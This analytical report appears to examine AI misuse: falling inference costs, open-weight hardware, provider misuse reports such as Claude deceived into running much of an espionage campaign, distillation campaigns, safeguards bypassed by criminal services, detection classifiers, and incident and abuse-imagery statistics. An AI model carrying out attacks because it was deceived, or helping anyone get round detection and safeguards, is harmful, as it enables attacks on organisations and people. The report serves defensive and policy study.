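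Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). On a software repair test it fell 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate uses only 13 data points and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

The price fell much faster for the best models. On the science questions, the cost of a score in the top group fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for a score in the bottom group. Dangerous abilities usually appear first in the best models, so the price of a new dangerous ability may at first fall faster than the average rate suggests.

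Gundlach and colleagues also estimated why costs fell. Hardware with the same performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a 1.4-fold decline. Better methods, such as training small models to imitate large ones, account for about a 3-fold decline. The rest seems to come from companies accepting lower profit margins, which can't continue indefinitely.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or 5-fold a year. The article calls Epoch AI's own 2025 figures less than ideal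 evidence, partly because they don't account for reasoning models. According to the article, the decline could slow because models below a certain size may never be good at long, independent work, and small models that imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

Price figures from later in 2026 don't hold ability fixed. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68. Some of this drop came from price cuts, including an 80% cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and some came from customers switching to simpler models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.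 Both rates are much slower than a 5-fold fall per year, probably because the models in each tier also improve.

Some prices rose in early 2026. Rent for Nvidia's H100 chips rose 40%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and Fast Company Middle East reported that Z.ai's API prices had risen 83% since the start of the year. By June, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to *The Epoch Brief*. A shortage like this slows the fall in the price of a given level of ability but need not stop it, because cheaper models keep reaching the same scores. Chips are also getting better at running AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

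### What a hacking task costs

AISI also recorded what the models cost to run when it compared open and closed models in July 2026. Each row of this table pairs an open model with an older closed one. AISI counted only the narrow tasks that both models solved on every attempt.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow task | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
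| One narrow task | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |
| One network attack run of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 1.8 |
| One network attack run of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |

These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies and notes that real costs may vary. V4-Pro's list price applies to DeepSeek's own service, where DeepSeek can see the requests. Someone who wants to avoid that has to pay for hardware instead.

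The narrow tasks in the table were easy for both models, so the savings may not apply to harder work. The cost of a network run is for one attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and V4-Pro got less far into the network than Opus 4.5. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help if V4-Pro fails by bad luck, but not if it lacks a skill that the attack requires.

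These numbers are not a sound basis for estimating a yearly trend. V4-Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5, and a 45-fold decline in five months would compound to more than 9,000-fold in a year. GLM-5.2 is newer than V4-Pro, yet a network run with it cost almost 40 times as much. Much of the difference in cost comes from how the developers build and price their models.

$85 is little money for someone who intends to break into a company, so a further fall to $1.19 would let few more people afford an attack. But it would let each attacker go after many more targets.

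### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain what happens when AI gets cheaper for everyone at once. Their model is about the cost of training. Money buys computation, and computation produces performance:

performance = f(g(money))

Training a model to a given level of ability costs less as hardware gets cheaper and training methods improve. Training a model to classify 93% of the pictures in a standard collection correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

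When a given level of AI performance gets cheaper, more people can afford it (the access effect), and those who could already afford it can buy better performance for the same money (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) earlier described the same two effects for training data.

Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups: developers who spend heavily to build the best models, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals. The big developers are the first to reach a new ability. After further improvements, companies can train a model with that ability, and later individuals can too, but by then the big developers are well ahead again. Dangerous abilities spread in the same order, so the big developers usually have a chance to discover a dangerous ability and prepare for it before others can reproduce it.

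The lead of developers with bigger budgets shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost no accuracy and other developers catch up.

Pilz and colleagues point out that an open-weight release lets other people use a model without paying to train it. The two effects also apply to the cost of running the model. As that cost falls, more people can afford one attempt, and a criminal group or a state with a fixed budget can afford more attempts or a stronger model.

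The newest abilities often need far more computation per task than older ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of matching the current best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of any fixed score fell. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times more than before. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A new ability can therefore be too expensive for most people at first, even if its price then falls quickly.

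### From prices to people: an illustration

A hypothetical harmful task costs $100,000 in model use when it first becomes possible. If the price falls 40-fold a year, as the price of matching GPT-4's score on the science questions did, the task costs $2,500 after one year and about $62 after two.

How many more people can pay as the price falls depends on how much money they have. Suppose 1 million people could each spend at least $100 on the task, and that this number is inversely proportional to the amount, so 100,000 could spend $1,000 and 1,000 could spend $100,000. The table shows the price and the number of people who could pay it, for three rates of decline.

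| Yearly decline | At the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | $100,000: 1,000 people | $2,500: 40,000 | $62: 1,000,000 | $1.56: 1,000,000 |
| 10-fold | $100,000: 1,000 people | $10,000: 10,000 | $1,000: 100,000 | $100: 1,000,000 |
| 5-fold | $100,000: 1,000 people | $20,000: 5,000 | $4,000: 25,000 | $800: 125,000 |

If the price falls 40-fold a year, everyone in the example can afford the ability within two years, but if it falls 5-fold a year, that takes more than four. A forecaster who applies the fast rates of 2023 and 2024 to a new ability could therefore expect it to spread years sooner than it does.

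People who can pay for the model also need everything else the task requires, such as a laboratory, the skill to act on the model's advice, or accomplices. Suppose that only one person in 100 has all of this. If people are equally likely to have it whatever their budget, the number able to carry out the task grows from 10 to 10,000 as the price falls, then stops however cheap the model becomes. If the people with laboratories are mostly people with money, the growth is smaller, because many of them could pay from the start. In the basic identity, the number able includes only people who have everything they need, so it can't grow in step with falling prices for long.

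### Hardware for open-weight models

A model's parameters have to fit in the chips' memory for it to run at a useful speed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with a list price under $2,500, has 32 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for a model with 33 billion parameters, which takes about 17 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed the same way, takes about 500 gigabytes, the memory of 16 such cards. Reported model sizes have stayed near a trillion parameters for three years, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), although several leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their models.

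Few individuals would buy a server for a model that big, but they can rent one. An Nvidia Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour in spring 2026, according to the investor Tunguz, up from $2.75 two months earlier. At that price, an eight-chip server, which has enough memory for a trillion parameters, costs about $33 an hour, or just under $800 a day. Tse and colleagues argue that inference cost keeps the largest open models in the hands of well-resourced actors. At these prices, their argument is convincing for a campaign that needs many servers for months, but much weaker for a single attempt.

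Hosting firms make open models even easier to use, because they run popular ones on their own servers and charge by the token. Anyone can set up such a service, so competition keeps prices close to the cost of the hardware. Like the provider of a closed model, a hosting firm can choose to monitor its customers. Closed models are getting cheap as well. According to Roytburg, OpenAI's finance chief said in September that GPT-5.6 Luna now cost less than some Chinese open-weight models. People who want to misuse a model may therefore run an open one themselves more for the privacy and lack of safeguards than for the price.

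A model that runs on a home computer offers the most privacy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that free tools already let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can monitor their use. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on the science questions in July 2025, about the same as the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months before.

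If that lag still holds and applies to hacking, a model running on a gaming computer will match Mythos Preview (April 2026) at hacking between October 2026 and April 2027. It will probably take longer. Epoch AI based its estimate on general tests, and it warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Breaking into a network also takes a long series of steps, and very small models may never do that kind of work well.

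### Cheaper defence

Low prices also help people who want to protect their software. At the prices AISI recorded, 1,000 narrow tasks would cost $12,500 with Opus 4.5 and $280 with V4-Pro. A software company could afford either, but a volunteer who maintains a free program might be able to afford the checks only at the lower price. The performance effect helps large defenders too. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use more copies of their better models to find weaknesses before attackers with weaker models do.

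This works less well where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give biology as an example, since even a very capable model may not find a cure for a harmful biological agent designed with a weaker model. In computer security, cheaper tokens speed up only part of the defenders' work, because people still have to test and install each patch.

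## Misuse that AI companies detect on their own services

A company that runs a closed model can see what its customers ask for, so it can find and publicly report some of the misuse. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since early 2024, and Anthropic and Google now publish them too. The reports describe individual cases in detail but are a poor basis for estimating how often misuse happens.

### Three cases from Anthropic

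Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described criminals using AI coding tools to extort money on a larger scale. One hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government, health care and emergency services. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025). The figure of 17 does not include failed attempts.

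Three months later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some attempts succeeded and that Anthropic banned the accounts. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. That percentage doesn't measure how much the group would have achieved without Claude.

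The most serious case from 2026 depends on what one counts. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) mentions an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target U.S. naval forces, which could have killed people. The most serious hacking case was probably a Russian espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic's evidence fits earlier public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. They stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa. They used Claude at every stage, from gathering information on targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, but people still chose the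 targets.

Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims. Microsoft had published its own report on part of the Russian campaign in July 2026, and Anthropic released technical traces of several operations, such as internet addresses, for other defenders to compare with their records. But only Anthropic has the conversations, so nobody else can check how much of the work Claude did. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". That is fair for estimates of Claude's share of the work, such as 80 to 90%, but too sweeping for the Russian break-ins.

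Anthropic also says that a year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled people. That may well be true, but it is much weaker evidence of uplift than a controlled study, because it is the judgement of investigators who had no comparison group of attackers working without AI. Anthropic warns against treating the AI's autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

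### How providers find and stop misuse

Detection usually begins with classifiers, automated systems that flag suspicious requests or patterns of use. Staff then look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details, network addresses or working hours. Investigators try to work out who is behind the accounts and what they want. If they find misuse, the company can ban all the linked accounts, warn victims, inform the authorities and adjust its classifiers.

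AI companies find some misuse through outside tips. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. The operation used Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station.

Human investigators are necessary because misuse is rare among a provider's customers. Suppose that 30 of every 100,000 accounts are misusing a model, and that a classifier flags half of those accounts but also 1% of the rest. It would flag 15 accounts that are misusing the model and about 1,000 that are not. If the company banned every flagged account, almost 99% of the bans would be mistakes.

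The provider of a closed model can also search past records when it discovers a new kind of misuse, and require suspicious customers to prove their identity. Nobody can do any of this for a model that people run on their own computers. A provider can sometimes act before any harm occurs. For example, Anthropic removed an account that a French advertising agency had used to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles. Most of the articles Anthropic identified had attracted few real readers. A social media company would have seen the campaign only once the posts were circulating.

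Stolen API keys make misuse harder to detect. Paying customers identify themselves with a secret key, so a thief who has the key can use the model at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. Banning the account behind a stolen key cuts off its owner, but the thief can switch to another key.

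### Vetted access

A provider can also limit who gets a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. In the basic identity, this keeps the number able small, and vetting should also lower the attempt rate among those who get access. However, defenders whom Anthropic didn't select had to manage with weaker models.

By September, Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models. Few people had access, they had been vetted, and the models had extra safeguards against hacking, so it is impossible to tell which of these explains the result. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

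Restricting a model makes the organisations with access to it more attractive targets. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into a company that supplies AI services, stole its keys, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get one, but none worked.

Staged access works only while the provider keeps the model's weights private. Z.ai ended staged access to GLM-5.3 after two weeks by publishing the weights. Even when a model stays closed, restricted access protects the public only until someone else releases a comparable model, which took five to seven months in the case of Mythos Preview.

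### Why the reports do not yield a rate

Calculating a rate of misuse requires the number of incidents, the number of users and a period. Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026. The number of incidents is harder to establish, because Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. The report describes six hacking operations in nine months, which is equivalent to eight a year, but this figure estimates how many cases Anthropic chooses to publish, which could be a tiny fraction of those it finds.

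Publishing only novel cases can also hide growth, because a company will report the first case of a kind and leave out later ones like it. In November 2025, it was news that a group had built a system in which AI carried out most of an attack. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen similar systems among every class of attacker it investigated.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. A single Anthropic case covers the work of several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom. One of their break-ins exposed data from thousands of the victim's customer organisations. The case could count as one incident, a handful or several thousand. Counting banned accounts instead can overstate the number of incidents, since one organisation can control thousands of accounts.

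The companies seldom publish the total number of users or requests alongside the cases they report. Even dividing the cases by the total number of users would give only a crude attempt rate, because most users could not carry out a serious attack with the model's help, and a provider does not know how many could.

The reports give some information about how often attacks succeed. The activist with the stolen keys got into at least 14 of 42 targets, or one in three. But a campaign that fails against every target is less likely to be notable, so the published success rates are probably higher than is typical.

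Better detection also raises the count, but a company can correct for this if it knows what share of misuse it catches. Suppose the provider from the earlier example has 10 million accounts, and 3,000 of them misuse its model each year. Its classifier flags 1,500 of those, but its investigators only have time to confirm 300. The next year the company doubles the number of investigators, and they confirm 600, even though 3,000 accounts are still misusing the model.

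The company can estimate the share it catches by having staff stage 100 realistic attempts each year without telling the investigators, and counting how many they catch:

estimated misuse = detected cases / share of staged attempts caught

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts misusing the model (unknown to the company) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Cases detected | 300 | 600 |
| Staged attempts caught, out of 100 | 10 | 20 |
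| Estimated accounts misusing the model | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 95% range for the estimate | 1,700–5,400 | 2,100–4,500 |

The detected count doubles, but the corrected estimate stays the same. The ranges are wide because they are based on only 100 staged attempts, so they are also consistent with a real rise or fall in misuse. The correction assumes that staged attempts are as hard to spot as real ones. If real offenders are more careful than the staff who imitate them, the true number is higher than the estimate.

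It is also hard to decide which attacks count as AI misuse. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in September 2026 that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, the number of AI-assisted attacks is the same as the number of attacks, and a rise in it may only reflect the spread of AI through ordinary work. It would then be more useful to know how many of those attacks would have failed, or never started, without AI. The same problem affects public incident databases and laws that require reporting.

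### Copying a model through its answers

API access can also help an ability spread to models the provider does not control. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train another model to imitate them. This practice is often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI sells tools for it. American companies object when competitors distill their models secretly and without permission.

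In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026). Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, based on technical traces and on timing that matched MiniMax's public product plans. It linked others to Moonshot through data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

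In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. The totals cover periods of such different lengths that daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
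| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, almost twelve times the February figure. Some of that increase may come from better detection or from counting more companies. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them.

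In September, three U.S. security agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out. This error is a reason not to rely on the list of models, though it doesn't refute the whole accusation.

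China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice, and said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In July, after U.S. officials said that Moonshot had used distillation to build Kimi K3, independent researchers objected that they saw no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Anthropic's September report addresses part of this objection by describing individual campaigns, but readers still have to trust the company's attribution.

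OpenAI also reported a campaign, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators had been trying since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working that a model produces before its answer. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence. Google (2026) reports that private companies all over the world, not only in China, frequently try to copy its models.

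Copying a model by training another on its outputs can transfer dangerous abilities. OpenAI trained one group of identical models on the full reasoning of its stronger models, and another on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The first group generally scored higher on hacking tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's findings. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges hardly touch on those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy.

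A model's safeguards can make its abilities harder to copy. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking ability of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, before releasing GLM-5.3. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai's staff turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected. One provider's safeguards may therefore achieve little if a competitor offers a similar model without them.

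It remains unclear how far copying shortens the capability lag. GLM-5.3 scored just below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's hacking index, and the U.S. agencies say Z.ai copied GPT-5.5 on a large scale. Copying could explain that score, but so could independent work by a developer a few months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence that a developer can match a particular model without copying it. It did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, although Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy either Mythos model by September. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, could still have benefited from copying other models, so restricting access to the strongest model may slow competitors without stopping them.

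### Where offenders go after a ban

Many banned users return with new accounts. The law and policy journal Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts in the copying campaigns, others replaced them within hours, and that a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. OpenAI now bans thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts in some weeks, according to 新智元. Bans make copying slower and more expensive, but a well-funded company can keep buying accounts.

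Offenders also combine models from different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. Offenders who do this lose less when one company bans them, because they can still use the other models.

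Offenders who switch between models do not necessarily move to open-weight ones, and some evidence suggests that they stay with closed models. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent model, actually ran on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. The trade in stolen keys also suggests that many offenders still preferred closed models in the first half of 2026, although they could have downloaded an open one for free. They may have preferred closed models for their quality, but a stolen key also saves the cost of hardware and hides the thief behind a legitimate customer's account.

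The companies' reports can hardly settle the question, because a provider cannot see what users do after they leave its service. Investigators who examine a victim's systems after a break-in are better placed, since they may find traces of AI use whichever model the attacker chose. Google's subsidiary Mandiant employs such investigators. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on their work and on misuse of Google's own Gemini models. The November edition also covers tools from other companies.

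Banned offenders may now be more likely to switch to models they can download. The cases in Anthropic's September report ended in August 2026, before anyone could download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Offenders banned in the spring had to accept a much weaker model, pay for hardware or find another way back into the service, whereas someone banned in December could download either of those much stronger models.

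## Public incident databases and the count of sexual deepfakes

An AI company can report only the misuse it finds on its own service. Public incident databases cover harm from any AI system, including models that people download and run themselves, but most of their information comes from news stories. There is more data on fake sexual images of real people and of children than on any other misuse, and specialist organisations also count these images.

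### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, accepts reports from anyone. Its editors count an event as an incident if an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. They file all reports about one event under a single number. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. The database's coverage therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people happen to read.

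AIID lists 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These totals change because editors keep adding older cases. TechRound (2026) reported an earlier count of 346 for 2025.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which collects cases automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The models then also classify the individual articles, and the event receives the most common classification. Finally, another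 model checks whether the event is already in the database.

The OECD's monitor, AIM, recorded an average of 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, with a peak of 435 in January. At the average rate, it would record about 3,900 in a year, almost eleven times as many as AIID. By September 2026, AIM held about 17,000 incidents and hazards.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its cases from AIID and uses a language model to label them by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check of such labels on ten incidents. Two human reviewers first labelled the incidents separately. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' final verdict at least as well as the reviewers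 had matched each other. The automated labels may be about as good as human ones, but ten incidents are too few to be sure, and severity ratings are unreliable whether a person or a model makes them.

### The share that is deliberate

The databases also contain accidents and errors, such as robotaxi crashes, wrongful arrests and court filings with invented citations. The MIT AI Risk Repository labels about half of AIID's incidents as intentional, and that share rose every year from 2021 to 2024. In an older version of the tracker, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. If that share held for all of 2025, about 206 of the year's 362 incidents were malicious. Of the 426 malicious cases in the older version, 329 (77%) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

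Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, according to the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). But the AI developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. News stories about a scam on Facebook, for example, name Facebook but seldom the tool that made the fake video. The databases therefore can't show how much misuse involves open-weight models.

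### Why a rising total is hard to interpret

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

A rise in any of them raises the total. Daniel Atherton, an editor at AIID, told TIME that the increase partly reflects closer attention from the press. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more coverage. That fall would be expected if much of the increase came from journalists writing more about AI in general, but it isn't proof, since AI news could also have grown faster than a real rise in harm.

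Editors' choices also affect how many entries are added. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new entries in AIID between November 2025 and January 2026. Between May and July 2026 there were 148, 37% more. But at least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed fake videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Other entries in the same batch describe events from as long ago as 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

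The OECD replaced its older classification software with language models in November 2024 and is still relabelling earlier cases. Until it finishes, comparing figures from before and after that date mixes two ways of deciding what counts as an incident.

Duplicates are a bigger problem for AIM than for AIID. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later story about a lawsuit or trial is likely to become a new event. Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. These cases are failures rather than misuse, but they show how much the counting method affects the totals. AIM had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

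They then estimated the true numbers from surveys, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI. Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so total harm grew by two thirds while the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which may be false. In a Monte Carlo simulation that allowed for errors in the inputs, 59% of the results showed growing use with less harm per conversation, 10% showed more harm per conversation without a fall in use, and the rest were inconclusive.

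The same method gave no answer for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. For deliberate misuse, the amount of use is usually as uncertain as the number of incidents.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared AIID with a more complete record, the collision reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California must file with the state within ten days of every collision. From January 2019 to February 2025, AIID never recorded more than 4 self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together. The researchers also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as rapid growth or a stable high level,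 and the resulting phases matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% by chance.

Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because companies must report minor bumps that the press ignores. But anyone relying on AIID would have misjudged when collisions were becoming more frequent. Criminals try to stay hidden, so there is no reason to expect news stories to track crimes better than they track car crashes.

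### Yearly figures for AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, has monitored AI-made material since 2023. Its analysts examine the images, so its figures don't depend on news coverage. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024 according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Reports containing such material rose by 154% over the same period, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

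| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI-made material | 193 | 491 | 2.5 times as many |
| AI-made images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 | 14% more |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images only | about 7,000 | about 4,600 | a third fewer |

The last row is the total minus the videos. Depending on the unit, AI-made abuse material grew slightly, more than doubled, rose very sharply or declined. All of these figures are correct. A report can contain one image or hundreds, so a few large collections can raise the number of images without adding many reports. The jump in videos is too large to be a counting artifact, and probably reflects the arrival of tools that make realistic video.

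Growth seems to have sped up since then. In October 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation said it had found more AI-made images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

AI-made material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation handles. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material, so the 491 reports with AI-made material were about one in 635. The true share is probably higher, because analysts often recognise an image as artificial only when they already know the real victim it depicts. Desmarais (2026) reports for Euronews that telling artificial images from photographs is getting harder. If the tools improve faster than analysts' ability to spot their output, the AI count could fall while the amount of AI-made material rises.

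The IWF and the British helpline Childline also run Report Remove, a service that children can use to report sexual images of themselves and have them taken down. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports involved images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. But because the reports come from victims, they can include images that circulated only within a school, where no analyst would have found them.

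### Open models and hosted services

Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open image models had added considerably to this harm. Abraham and colleagues explain why it is hard to reverse. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests at once, because a few identifiable companies ran all such cars. But people had copied openly shared deepfake software thousands of times before any regulator took an interest, and nobody can recall those copies.

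Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents of all kinds in AIID between March 2017 and September 2025. The monthly count stayed near zero until the end of 2022 and surged in 2023. After adjusting for press attention and the availability of tools, they dated the lasting increase earlier, to March 2022. They measured availability by the number of bookmarks that eight popular deepfake programs had on GitHub, a code-sharing site. This measure is rough because people can bookmark a program without using it, and many people use deepfake apps without visiting GitHub.

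They also report that deepfake risk fell after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020, but not after later international declarations and laws. They conclude that rules work when they apply to a platform that can enforce them. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. AIID recorded hardly any deepfakes in 2020, so a few cases more or less could have produced the apparent drop.

Hosted services can cause the same harm on a much larger scale, because they already have millions of users, who don't need special hardware or have to install anything. In late December 2025, xAI updated Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Users could then make sexualised images of real women and minors in large numbers. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour.

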